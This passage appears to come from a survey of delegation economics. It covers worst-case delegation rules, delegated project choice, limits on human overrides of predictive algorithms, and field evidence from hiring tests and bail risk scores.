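$$a_0 = b\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}e^{1-1/b}\right)$$

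and the worst-case regret is $a_0^2$. At $b = 1/2$ the default is about 8.2 hires, the gap runs up to about 11.8, and the worst-case regret is 0.166.

These formulas come from a trade-off between responding to the manager's information and keeping the outcome predictable. With quadratic losses, only the average decision $\mu(\theta)$ and its variance $\tau(\theta)$ matter in each state, and regret is $(\mu-\theta)^2+\tau$. The firm wants the average to rise with the state. But while the average is below the manager's favourite, $\theta+b$, the manager is tempted to act as if the state were higher. A higher average must therefore come with more variance, which the manager dislikes:

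$$\tau' = 2(\theta+b-\mu)\,\mu'$$

Substituting this into the formula for regret shows that it changes with the state at the rate $2b\mu' - 2(\mu-\theta)$. If regret were below its maximum in some state, the firm could reduce that maximum by letting the average rise faster there and starting from a lower average in state 0. So under the best rule, regret stays constant while the average is rising, which requires $\mu' = (\mu-\theta)/b$.

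In states above $1-b$ the manager wants more than the firm could ever need, so the rule stops responding. The average stays at $1-b/2$, halfway between the lowest and highest of those states. Solving backwards from that point gives

$$\mu(\theta) = \theta + b - \tfrac{b}{2}\,e^{(\theta+b-1)/b}$$

for states up to $1-b$. At $\theta = 0$ this is $a_0$. Variance in the lowest state would only add to the loss, so the decision there is certain and the regret is $a_0^2$.

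The gap keeps the manager at the default when the firm needs few people. In the lowest state, the manager wants ten hires and the default is about eight. If the firm also allowed nine, the manager would choose nine. The lowest decision above the default that the firm can safely allow is $2b-a_0$, or about twelve hires, because it is as far above the manager's favourite as the default is below it. A single interval would not keep the manager at the default, since an interval containing both the default and twelve would also contain nine. According to *Delegation without Priors*, every optimal random delegation rule has this default and this gap, and no other random mechanism has a lower worst-case regret.

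The same rule remains optimal when the firm knows only that the bias lies between zero and $b$, even if the bias depends on the state in an unknown way. For any list, a manager with a smaller bias chooses the same decision or a lower one. A lower choice never leaves the firm worse off, because a manager who wants more than the firm does would pick the lower option only if it were at least as good for the firm too. The largest possible bias is therefore the worst for the firm, so it can set the rule as if the bias were $b$.

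McGovern, Napp and Zheng (2026), in *Prior-Free Delegation*, let the bias vary with the state in a known way. If the principal and agent nearly agree in low states, the principal can let the agent decide there and use lotteries only in higher states. If the agent reacts too little to the state, the principal wants the agent to choose more extreme decisions, so the best rule makes moderate ones riskier. This rule uses a lottery even in the state where both want the same decision.

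### What the caution costs

One objection to worst-case rules is that they give up too much in ordinary conditions to protect against unlikely ones. In the uniform model, regret under the random rule is $a_0^2$ in states up to $1-b$ and somewhat less in higher states, so if all states are equally likely, the expected loss is $a_0^2 - b^3/6$.

| Bias $b$ | Worst case, best fixed list | Worst case, best random rule | Expected loss of the random rule if states are equally likely | Lowest possible expected loss if states are equally likely |
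|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0098 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.042 |
| 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.126 | 0.116 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.166 | 0.146 | 0.083 |
| 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.161 | 0.083 |

At $b = 1/2$, the lottery cuts the worst-case loss by a third. But if the states are equally likely, the firm loses 0.146 on average, 75% more than if it had hired ten people every time. For small biases, the lottery hardly reduces the worst-case loss.

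The odds that would justify the random rule are peculiar. At $b = 1/2$, the branch would need nobody 18% of the time, all twenty people 30% of the time, and fewer than ten the rest of the time. Under those odds, no rule has an expected loss below 0.166. A firm that finds these odds implausible knows something about the true odds and should use it. Even a little knowledge can change the form of the best rule. *Delegation without Priors* cites related models in which the principal knows the average state, and the best rules in those models are again intervals, sometimes with random limits.

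Caution about the bias can also increase the firm's loss. Suppose the firm sets the rule for a bias of 0.5 when the manager's true bias is only 0.1. The guarantee still holds, but if the branch needs nobody, the manager would like to hire two people, and the lowest decision on any list is the default of eight. The firm loses 0.166, compared with 0.01 if the manager had full freedom.

Worst-case reasoning also removes the gain from bundling decisions. Letting the manager divide a fixed total of twenty between two teams helped because the teams' needs were independent. If both teams always need the same number, the manager gives each team ten and the firm learns nothing. A principal who knows nothing about how the states are related has to allow for this possibility. McGovern and colleagues prove that a separate rule for each decision is then optimal, provided the decisions affect payoffs separately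 and the preferences are similar across them.

### Choosing among separate projects

So far the permitted decisions have been points on a scale, all of them feasible. Often the agent instead has a few distinct options, and the principal does not know what they are. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, study a principal who can verify the project the agent picks but never sees the alternatives.

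Armstrong and Vickers (2008) explain in the working-paper version that their original question was about mergers. Suppose a company could make either of two acquisitions. The first would raise its profit by 10 and cost consumers 4, a total gain of 6. The second would raise its profit by 5 and benefit consumers by 3, a total gain of 8. If the regulator approves every merger with a positive total gain, the company will propose the first because it is more profitable. If the regulator approves only mergers that do not harm consumers, the company has to propose the second. But if only the first is possible, the stricter rule blocks it, and the total gain of 6 is lost.

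Armstrong and Vickers show that whenever the agent sometimes has a choice, the principal should forbid some projects that are worth having. Forbidding a project that barely benefits the principal costs almost nothing, and sometimes the agent will then turn to one that benefits the principal a good deal. The best rule sets a minimum value to the principal that depends on the agent's own gain $u$. In one example, the principal cares only about the project's value to themselves, which is equally likely to be anything from $-1$ to 1. The agent's gain is independent of it and uniform between 0 and 1, and the number of available projects is random (Poisson) with mean $m$. The minimum is then

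$$r(u) = \frac{mu}{4+mu}$$

When the agent has two projects to choose from on average, a project that gives the agent 0.5 must be worth at least 0.2 to the principal to be permitted, and one that gives the agent 1 must be worth at least 0.33. With ten projects on average, the minimum for a project that gives the agent 1 rises to 0.71. The principal can be stricter because the agent probably has something else to propose. If the agent has to work to find projects, the principal may instead permit some harmful ones to keep the agent searching.

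### An acceptance threshold that guarantees half

To calculate $r(u)$, the principal must know how both sides' payoffs are distributed. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) gives a rule that requires much less information. The agent examines $n$ options and proposes one, and the principal accepts it if its value to the principal is at least $t$. The threshold $t$ is the median of the best option's value, so at least one option passes half the time. (If the best value has a positive probability of equaling $t$ exactly, the principal may have to require strictly more than $t$.) Whatever the agent's preferences, the principal then expects at least half of what they would get by examining the same options and taking the best.

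The proof is short. Let $x_i$ be the value of option $i$ to the principal, let $x^*$ be the highest of these values, and let $(x_i-t)^+$ be the amount by which option $i$ exceeds the threshold, or zero if it falls short. The best option can't be worth more than the threshold plus all the excesses together:

$$E[x^*] \le t + \sum_i E\left[(x_i-t)^+\right]$$

Under delegation, some option passes half the time, and the principal then gets at least $t$, which contributes $t/2$. For any single option, the probability that none of the others passes is at least one half. In that case, if this option passes, the agent has no other acceptable option to propose, and the principal gets its full excess over $t$. Adding these contributions gives at least half of the right-hand side. The argument needs the options' values to be independent and the agent to prefer an accepted proposal to none.

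No rule can guarantee more in general. Suppose the agent examines many options. Nearly all are worth about 1 to the principal, but with probability 1 in 1,000 one of them is worth 1,000, and the agent likes that one least. A principal who searched alone would expect about 2. If the principal accepts ordinary options, the agent always proposes one worth 1, and if the principal accepts only the rare one, the expected value is also 1. The guarantee rises to $1-1/e$, about 63%, if the two sides' values are independent and ties have probability zero.

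Suppose a manager proposes one of three job candidates, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the firm. A firm that could assess all three itself would hire one worth 75 on average. The best of the three is worth more than 79.4 half the time, so 79.4 is the threshold with the guarantee. The table compares it with a threshold of 50, both for a manager whose tastes are unrelated to the firm's and for one who always proposes the worst candidate the firm will accept.

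| Threshold | Expected value, unrelated tastes | Expected value, opposed tastes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 25 |
| 50 | 66 | 61 |
| 79.4 | 45 | 44 |

Both results for the threshold of 79.4 exceed the guaranteed 37.5, but a threshold of 50 does much better. The higher threshold leaves the job unfilled half the time. It is designed to perform acceptably even when most of the value lies in rare, outstanding candidates, which is not the case here. A firm that knows the whole distribution should use that knowledge to set the threshold, and treat the one-half guarantee as a limit on how badly delegation can go.

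According to *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, a principal with a single agent and no knowledge of the distribution of candidates' values can't choose a rule that guarantees a fixed share of what the principal could get alone. If good candidates might be worth 10 or 10,000, any threshold may turn out to be so high that none pass or so low that all do. The reading list mentions two ways around this. A principal who deals with the same agent repeatedly can learn the distribution from past proposals. If there are several similar agents who know each other's options, they can compete to have their proposals chosen, which guarantees the principal a fixed share even without knowing the distribution.

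### When the principal cannot simply see the value

Kleinberg and Kleinberg assume that the principal can see what a proposed option is worth. *Simple Delegated Choice* (Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart, 2022) studies a principal who cannot, and who can only allow or forbid each option in advance. The agent values each option as the principal does, plus a known bias for that option. Suppose there are ten machines, each of which suits the job with probability 1/10, and the operator's biases are strong enough to outweigh suitability. The operator always picks their favourite among the permitted machines, so every list gives the firm a 10% chance of a suitable one. If the firm could see which machines were suitable, it would find one 65% of the time. With more machines, the ratio between these two chances can grow without limit. However, if the options' values are independent, a rule such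 as a budget, which bans every option whose bias exceeds some limit, can achieve at least a third of what the best list would.

In intermediate cases, the principal can check proposals at a cost. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection*, Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues (2025) let the agent lie about a proposal's value, while the principal can pay to inspect any option or choose one without inspecting it. They find that neither inspection nor delegation is reliable by itself. If only one candidate in a hundred is good, a firm working alone pays for many inspections before finding that person, whereas a manager could identify them immediately. But if inspection is very expensive, requiring it for every proposal can be worse than choosing a candidate without inspection.

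If consulting the agent is free, the principal can secure at least a third of what the best possible mechanism would earn by choosing between two simple rules. The first picks the option with the highest average value without inspecting anything. The second asks the agent for a single proposal, inspects it and accepts it if it passes a threshold. The principal works out beforehand which rule has the higher expected payoff and uses that one. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove this guarantee by showing that no mechanism can earn more than $A + B$, where $A$ is the highest average value of any option and $B$ is the expected value of the best option net of its inspection cost. The first rule earns $A$ and the second earns at least $B/2$. If the better of the two earns $M$, then $A$ is at most $M$ and $B$ is at most $2M$, so the best mechanism earns at most $3M$.

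With equal inspection costs, the guaranteed share rises to a half. If consulting the agent costs a quarter of $B$, the share falls to a quarter. For some intermediate consulting costs, nobody yet knows whether any fixed share can be guaranteed.

These fractions are less reassuring than the Kleinbergs' fraction of one half, because they compare the rule with the best mechanism for a principal who must pay for inspection. No mechanism can guarantee a fixed share of what the principal would get if she could see everything for free.

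### Keeping a promise to leave things to chance

All these rules require the principal to turn down options they would like to accept. If a manager reports that no candidate reaches the threshold, the firm is tempted to lower it. An example from Armstrong and Vickers shows that random permissions make this problem worse. An agent has two projects. Each is equally likely to be good, worth 1 to the principal and 0.5 to the agent, or poor, worth 0.1 to the principal and 0.9 to the agent. If only good projects are permitted, the principal's expected payoff is 0.75.

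The principal could also promise to approve a poor project with probability one half and allow no second proposal after a rejection. An agent with a good project and a poor one still proposes the good one, because a certain payoff of 0.5 is better than an even chance of 0.9. An agent with two poor projects now has some chance of approval, and the principal's expected payoff rises to 0.7625. But when an agent proposes a poor project, the principal learns that the agent has nothing better and would then rather approve it for certain. If agents expect that, they propose a poor project whenever they have one, and the principal's expected payoff falls to 0.325.

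Reputation can hold a principal to a fixed cap, because everyone can see when the principal breaks it. Reputation is a weaker safeguard for a lottery, because a single approval or refusal looks the same whether or not the draw was honest. Armstrong and Vickers left lotteries out of their main analysis partly because they found it hard to imagine a principal committing to one.

*Delegation without Priors* offers a more practical version of its rule. The firm draws the floor of the interval at random and announces it, and the manager either keeps the default or applies for more. An application succeeds with a fixed probability, and a successful manager chooses freely from the interval. The manager has to see the floor before applying, because otherwise they would be comparing the default with an average over all possible floors. Some companies approve large investments in a similar way, keeping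 a project at its current scale until it passes a review and then giving it a much larger budget. The paper suggests that such rules might help explain why companies' investment tends to be either very small or fairly large, though economists usually explain that pattern by the fixed costs of making any change.

Staged approval makes the rule easier to run, but the firm must still decide by lottery after an application shows that the branch probably needs more people. The firm could ask an outsider to run the lottery. With a bias of five hires, though, the lottery lowers the worst-case loss only from 0.063 to 0.059, so a firm that doubts it could stick to the lottery gives up little by using an ordinary cap.

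## Replacing the agent or permitting overrides of the algorithm

A principal with no information about the individual case depends entirely on what the human agent knows. An algorithm that predicts the state reduces this dependence, because the principal can follow the prediction instead. The principal can also let the agent decide, or start from the algorithm's recommendation and let the agent depart from it within limits. These three options are easiest to compare when the agent already has their information, because the only question is then how they use it.

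### Limiting the size of an override

In the uniform-quadratic model, suppose the algorithm narrows the state to a range of width $w$, within which every value is equally likely. The firm and the manager both see this range, but the manager also knows the exact state and prefers an action $b$ higher than the firm does. If the algorithm decides, it should choose the middle of the range, and the firm's expected loss is the variance, $w^2/12$. If the manager decides freely, the loss is $b^2$, however good the prediction is.

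To limit the manager, the firm solves the original delegation problem on a smaller scale. The best cap is $b$ below the top of the range, and the manager never wants less than $b$ above the bottom. The decisions worth permitting therefore span $w-2b$, or $w/2-b$ on either side of the algorithm's recommendation. The cap now binds in a share $2b/w$ of states instead of $2b$, so the expected loss becomes

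$$L = b^2-\frac{4b^3}{3w}$$

When $w$ is $2b$ or less, full automation with no overrides is best. The table shows the losses for $b = 0.1$, which corresponds to a bias of two hires on the scale of twenty.

| Width of the predicted range $w$ | Human decides freely | Algorithm decides | Overrides within the best limits | Span of permitted decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no prediction) | 0.0100 | 0.0833 | 0.0087 | 0.8 |
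| 0.4 | 0.0100 | 0.0133 | 0.0067 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.0100 | 0.0075 | 0.0056 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0 |

With $w = 0.4$, the algorithm might predict that the firm needs between six and fourteen people and recommend ten. The manager is then allowed to hire between eight and twelve. With $w = 0.3$, the algorithm does better than a manager with full freedom, but a manager who may depart from its recommendation by one hire does better than both. A firm that only compared the manager's record with the algorithm's would automate the decision in this second case and miss the improvement from allowing limited overrides.

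The improvement is small near the point where automation takes over. Permitting overrides instead of automating reduces the loss by

$$\frac{(w-2b)^2(w+4b)}{12w}$$

which is only 0.0005 at $w = 0.25$. If the firm has to pay someone to review each recommendation, it should therefore automate somewhat before $w$ falls to $2b$.

The calculation assumes that the firm knows $b$, and this knowledge becomes more valuable as the algorithm improves. If the firm believes the bias is 0.2 when it is 0.1, the cap it sets without a prediction raises the loss from 0.0087 to 0.0100. With $w = 0.4$, the same mistake would lead the firm to automate completely and lose 0.0133 instead of 0.0067.

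Another assumption is that the state always lies within the predicted range. If the firm won a large contract yesterday and the algorithm has no record of it, the branch may need eighteen people though the algorithm recommends ten. A manager who may add only two cannot correct the error. A firm that expects rare but large errors needs a limit that allows a few large departures from the recommendation.

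### Limiting overrides across many decisions

One such limit applies to the average of many decisions. Frankel (2019), in *Selecting Applicants*, studies a firm that hires a fixed share of a large pool. Everyone sees each applicant's test score. The manager also learns something from the interview, and likes or dislikes each applicant for reasons unrelated to quality. The firm could hire strictly by score, which Frankel calls no discretion, or let the manager choose freely. The best contract lets the manager hire anyone, as long as the average score of those hired meets a set minimum.

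The floor works because the manager must offset every low-scoring hire with a high-scoring one, and so hires low scorers only if they seem especially good. In effect, the manager ranks applicants by $u + \lambda t$, where $u$ is the manager's own valuation, $t$ is the test score and $\lambda$ is the weight that the floor leads the manager to put on each point. If quality, errors and biases all follow normal distributions, the firm's best estimate of an applicant's quality is also a weighted sum of $u$ and $t$, and the right floor makes the manager's ranking match this estimate. No contract can do better, because the firm cannot distinguish between two applicants with the same $u$ and $t$, even if the manager values one for ability and the other out of personal liking.

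The same contract can take the form of an acceptance rate for each score. The best rates follow an S-curve, close to zero for very low scores and close to one for very high scores. The curve is steeper, leaving less discretion, if the manager is more biased or learns less from interviews.

The table below applies Frankel's formulas to a firm that hires half its applicants. The test and the interview each measure quality with an error as large as the variation in quality. The middle columns show the average quality of those hired, in standard deviations above the average applicant.

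| Strength of the manager's bias (standard deviation) | Hiring by test alone | Full discretion | Best contract | Floor on the average test score (standard deviations above the mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

A strongly biased manager does worse than the test with full discretion but slightly better under the right floor, even though that floor is close to 0.80, the highest average possible when choosing half the applicants.

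These floors assume that the firm knows how biased and how well informed the manager is, but Frankel also considers a firm that doesn't. Managers may want to hire low scorers because the interviews were informative, which is a good reason to allow it, or because they like them personally, which is not. If the firm is unsure only about the strength of the bias, it should require every manager's hires to have the same average test score. If it is unsure how well informed managers are, then under some conditions on its beliefs it should set a floor and let managers exceed it. Managers who learn little from interviews may then choose to rely more on the test.

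The floor is only approximately optimal when the applicant pool is small. In Frankel's calculations for firms that hire a third of their applicants, from pools of 12 to 96, it still achieved a large share of the possible gain.

An organisation can also limit how often the human overrides the algorithm. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who assigns scarce housing. The default rule gives each place to the more vulnerable of two households. The caseworker may give it to the other household if that household would benefit more, but only $K$ times in $T$ periods.

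The caseworker should use an override when the gain exceeds the value of saving the override for later. With two periods and one override left, that value is the expected gain from overriding in the last period. If a household's possible benefit is equally likely to take any value between zero and some maximum, the caseworker overrides in the first period 35% of the time. If most benefits are modest and a few are enormous, as in a Pareto distribution with exponent 1.5, the caseworker does so only 17% of the time, because waiting for an exceptional case is worth more. Doubling every benefit doubles both the gains and the value of saving the override, so the percentages stay the same.

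A cap on the number of overrides allows large corrections but does not control how the human uses them. Pokharel and colleagues assume that the caseworker maximises total welfare, so an override never counts as a mistake. A principal whose actual goal is to serve the most vulnerable would see every override as a loss. They also take the cap as given by scarce housing places and limited supervision, rather than deriving it as the principal's best rule.

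### Decisions with only two options

A yes-or-no decision leaves no room for a small override. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) uses the example of child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm assigns a risk score to each report of maltreatment. A score above certain thresholds automatically triggers an investigation. Otherwise, a social worker sees the score and decides whether to investigate. The worker may know things the algorithm cannot take into account, but may also investigate too rarely because investigations are a burden to them.

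Suppose the county wants an investigation whenever the probability of maltreatment exceeds 0.4, but the worker investigates only above 0.6. The score puts the probability at 0.5. If the worker's own information will move it to either 0.2 or 0.8, the county should delegate, because the county and the worker would both close the case at 0.2 and investigate at 0.8. If that information will instead move it to either 0.3 or 0.55, the worker will close the case either way, although the county would investigate at 0.55.

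Xu proves that delegation strictly helps if and only if the worker's signal can move the belief from below both cutoffs to above both:

$$\mu_{\text{low}} < \{\bar\mu_P,\ \bar\mu_A\} < \mu_{\text{high}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{low}}$ and $\mu_{\text{high}}$ are the worker's possible beliefs after the signal, and $\bar\mu_P$ and $\bar\mu_A$ are the principal's and the agent's cutoffs.

A county that loses 0.6 when it misses a true case and 0.4 when it investigates needlessly has a cutoff of 0.4. At a probability of 0.5, the county would investigate on the score alone, with an expected loss of 0.20. Delegating to the worker whose beliefs will be 0.2 or 0.8 lowers the expected loss from 0.20 to 0.10, while delegating to the worker whose beliefs will be 0.3 or 0.55 raises it from 0.20 to 0.30. Delegation can therefore be unjustified even when the worker's possible beliefs are further apart than the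 two cutoffs, as 0.3 and 0.55 are.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lower decision quality

The score also affects how the worker uses their own information. Suppose 30% of reports are true and the worker's private signal is right 80% of the time. Without an algorithm, a worrying signal raises the probability that a report is true to 0.63, and the worker investigates. A reassuring signal lowers it to 0.10, and the worker closes the case. The county's expected loss is 0.092.

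Now the county introduces an algorithm that flags one report in thirteen as 90% likely to be true and puts the rest at 25%. These probabilities are correct. But in an unflagged case, a worrying signal raises the probability only to 57%, below the worker's cutoff, so the worker closes every unflagged case. Taking the decision away from the worker does not help, because the county would also close these cases at 25%. The expected loss rises to 0.142.

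Xu proposes making the score less informative in one direction. The county could flag only one report in 23, with flagged reports still having a 90% chance of being true. The remaining reports would average a 27.3% chance, just high enough for a worrying signal to raise it to 60%, where the worker is exactly undecided. If the worker investigates in that case, the loss falls to 0.089, slightly below the loss with no algorithm. The weaker score leaves more true reports unflagged so that the worker continues to act on their own signals.

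The county would not need this adjustment if the algorithm were much more accurate. If the algorithm could sort reports into those with a 5% probability and those with a 90% probability, the county could act on the score alone and lose only 0.033. Accuracy is harmful in an intermediate range, where the score is accurate enough to change the worker's behaviour but not accurate enough to replace the worker.

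The adjustment depends on knowing the worker's bias precisely. Xu assumes that both parties' preferences and the quality of the worker's information are common knowledge. If the worker's cutoff is really 0.65, the weakened score leads to a loss of 0.158, and the county would have done better with the full score. Workers may also stop trusting an algorithm if they discover that it withholds information, and Xu suggests testing this in experiments.

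The most accurate algorithm can be the wrong choice even when everyone has the same aims. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies a person who decides which tasks to hand to a machine and does not review its work. Suppose a traveller knows whether a trip is business or personal, and the machine knows only whether fares are low or high. The right price is 600 for any business trip. For a personal trip, it is 200 when fares are low and 400 when they are high. All four combinations are equally likely, and the loss is the square of the error.

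The most accurate machine averages over both kinds of trip and pays 400 or 500. On personal trips it does worse than the traveller, who would always pay 300, so the traveller never uses it. A machine that pays 200 or 400 has twice the average loss across all trips. But the traveller uses it only for personal trips, where it is always right, and books business trips correctly without it. Greenwood and colleagues show that designing a machine for the cases in which people will use it can bring arbitrarily large gains, although finding the best design is computationally hard in general.

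### Requiring a human to decide

Some rules require human involvement whatever the algorithm predicts. Xu cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, and models this as a duty always to delegate. That is stricter than the Act's wording, since a person can oversee a system without having an unlimited right to overrule it. Some organisations give people that right, however, and Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024), in *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, report that inspectors often used it without improving outcomes.

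In the child-protection example, suppose the score puts the probability at 0.7. The county would investigate, with an expected loss of 0.12, and a worker with almost no information of their own would do the same. A worker whose information moves the probability to 0.5 or 0.9, each equally likely, closes the case at 0.5, and the expected loss rises to 0.17. With a better informed worker, whose belief moves to 0.3 or 0.95, the expected loss falls to 0.08. So a moderately informed worker can be worse for the county than an uninformed one, because their information changes their own decision but would not change the county's. The county can avoid this harm by investigating directly, unless it must always delegate.

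An unbiased human may still misuse the algorithm. Suppose a manager reads a résumé and then sees a score based largely on it. A manager who treats the score as independent evidence counts the résumé twice, a mistake known as correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that full automation is never optimal if the human combines the evidence perfectly, because the human's own information always adds something. With correlation neglect, full automation becomes optimal once the AI is capable enough. The AI only has to be better than the human if the two sources overlap heavily, but it has to be better by some margin if they overlap moderately.

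The best arrangement can therefore differ from case to case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested policies for dividing the work in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy automated cases where the AI was confident and gave humans the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases, and showing humans the prediction added a negligible amount. If $w$ varies between cases, the override calculation leads to a similar policy of automating cases where the predicted range is narrow and allowing wider overrides where it is broad.

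*Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) gives a different reason to leave some decisions to humans. People who supply information to a fully automated rule may answer in a way that reveals nothing, and the rule cannot respond. A human who interprets the answers can change this.

Suppose borrowers always want the largest possible loan and must answer "low" or "high" to a question. In half the cases, an algorithm lends nothing after "low" and the maximum after "high". In the other half, a loan officer who shares the bank's aims considers the answer and lends whatever seems best. If borrowers use both answers, they must expect the same average loan from each, so the officer must lend the maximum after "low" and nothing after "high". The officer would do this only if all the good risks answer "low" and all the bad risks answer "high", which means the officer can tell them apart by their answers.

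This algorithm uses the answers badly because it lends the maximum to bad risks. Under the best rule that Iakovlev derives, the algorithm decides most cases, and the small chance that a human decides instead is enough to keep borrowers' answers informative. The result assumes that the bank knows what borrowers want. It also assumes that borrowers don't ignore the question, which no rule of this kind can guarantee.

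### Automating the work below the manager

Automation can shift decision authority even when it neither predicts the state nor makes the decision. *Strategic Automation and Decision-making Authority* (Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim, 2019) describes a carmaker with an established gasoline division and a new electric one. Someone must choose $d$, how much the company favours electric cars. The gasoline division does best at $d = 0$, and the electric division does best when $d$ matches a market shift $\theta$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Only the electric division's manager observes $\theta$. That manager gives the gasoline division's profit a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, whereas headquarters gives both divisions full weight.

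An automated task produces the same output whatever $d$ is. If the company automates a share $\zeta_1$ of the electric division's tasks and $\zeta_0$ of the gasoline division's, the loss from a poor decision is proportional to

$$(1-\zeta_1)(\theta-d)^2 + (1-\zeta_0)\,d^2$$

The company can split a total automation capacity $\zeta$, which is too small to automate a whole division, between the electric and gasoline divisions. If headquarters decides, the company should automate the electric division, because that is where headquarters' ignorance of $\theta$ causes losses. If the manager decides, the company should automate the gasoline division to protect it from the manager's bias.

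Headquarters should take the decision itself if the share of a division's tasks it can automate, $\zeta$, is at least $3 - 1/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, that share is half. The manager then loses authority even though nobody has automated the manager's job. This threshold applies only when $\alpha$ is between 1/3 and 1/2. A manager with a lower $\alpha$ is too biased to ever be given the decision, and one with a higher $\alpha$ should always keep it.

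Even within that range, who decides may make little difference. With $\alpha = 0.4$ and no automation, the expected value of the loss expression is 0.197 if the manager decides and 0.208 if headquarters does. When the company can automate 80% of a division, the figures are 0.0590 and 0.0583. Automation reduces the loss far more than changing who decides.

Dogan and colleagues assume that headquarters knows $\alpha$. They also consider the case in which headquarters can ask the manager for advice. This makes centralisation more attractive, and automation now affects the choice when $\alpha$ is between 0.6 and about 0.7. But automating the electric division also makes the advice less informative, because headquarters then has less reason to adapt to the electric car market. Its preferred decision moves further from the manager's, which gives the manager more reason to exaggerate.

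## Evidence from limiting human discretion

The right limit on overrides depends on managers' bias and private information, neither of which a firm can observe directly. The firm can instead compare what happened after managers overruled the algorithm with what would have happened if they had followed it. The latter is hard to establish because nobody sees how a rejected applicant would have performed.

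### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman and colleagues published the founding field study in 2018, using the colour test from the hiring example. Their data cover 445 managers, about 400,000 applicants and the 91,000 people hired after the 15 firms adopted the test. They measured how long each worker stayed. Early departures were expensive because new workers received several weeks of paid training, and half of those who had left did so within 99 days. The test contained useful information, since workers hired after a location adopted it stayed about 25% longer.

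An exception means hiring a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one of each colour. The manager has hired a yellow applicant over two green ones, which counts as two exceptions. Hiring both yellow applicants would have made six, the maximum, so the exception rate is one third. The average rate in the data was 22%.

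Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers at the same location with similar applicants, a rate of exceptions to the test one standard deviation higher went with 6% shorter job tenure among the workers hired. If managers departed from the test only when they had good information, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers than their colleagues.

Discretion was not randomly assigned, so other differences between managers could explain the result. The data also omit job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. But the result also held in applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that all of them declined.

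Another check compared applicants whom a manager passed over in one month, but the firm hired later, with the applicants chosen ahead of them. Green applicants passed over for a yellow applicant stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicant, although this estimate is imprecise. When the applicant chosen first was red, the greens passed over stayed 14% longer than the red applicant, and the yellows stayed 12% longer.

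These comparisons suggest that many exceptions were mistaken or biased, but they do not show that a firm should forbid all exceptions. The work was also simple and done individually, and the managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little opportunity to learn from their hiring mistakes.

### Judges who overruled a risk score

American bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges received a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain. The city used this version of the score from 2016 to early 2020. By law, its judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

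A judge may overrule the algorithm simply because they are more lenient or stricter than its designers. Angelova and colleagues separated leniency from skill by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 70% of defendants, the benchmark is the misconduct rate that would follow from releasing the 70% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who disagrees with the algorithm only about how many people to release will match the benchmark.

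The benchmark includes some defendants whom judges detained, and nobody knows what those defendants would have done if released. Leaving them out would distort the comparison, because judges may have detained them for good reasons not reflected in the score. But the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so judges faced similar defendants, although they released different shares of them.

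Suppose that, among all defendants whose scores fall below some cutoff, judges who release 80% see misconduct among 12% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it among 14%. Extending this trend in a straight line to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate of 16% for the whole group, including the defendants whom most judges would have detained. Angelova and colleagues repeated this for many cutoffs to obtain a benchmark for every judge's release rate.

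Without the extrapolation, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on how many of the detained defendants would have offended if released. The results were similar with straight lines, with more flexible curves, and with a method that extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge and puts bounds on the rest.

On average, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points (15%) at the same release rate. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Most judges' overrides were no better than random ones.

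Better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. A cap on overrides would therefore restrict the better judges as much as the worse ones. To tell them apart, the city would have to track the outcomes of each judge's decisions.

The difference seems to come from how judges used information that was not in the score. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the worse judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release.

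### Finding the best division of cases

The hiring and bail studies evaluate overrides that people chose to make. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues instead looked for the best way to divide cases in advance. They could not test all of the infinitely many arrangements, so they measured a single curve that predicts how well each would work.

Participants classified statements as true or false. Let $x$ be the AI's probability that a statement is true. The probability is calibrated, so 70% of the statements rated 0.7 really are true. Let $V(x)$ be the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing $x$. If the AI decides alone, its accuracy is $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. The best accuracy available after disclosing or acting on $x$ is therefore

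$$W(x) = \max\{V(x),\ x,\ 1-x\}$$

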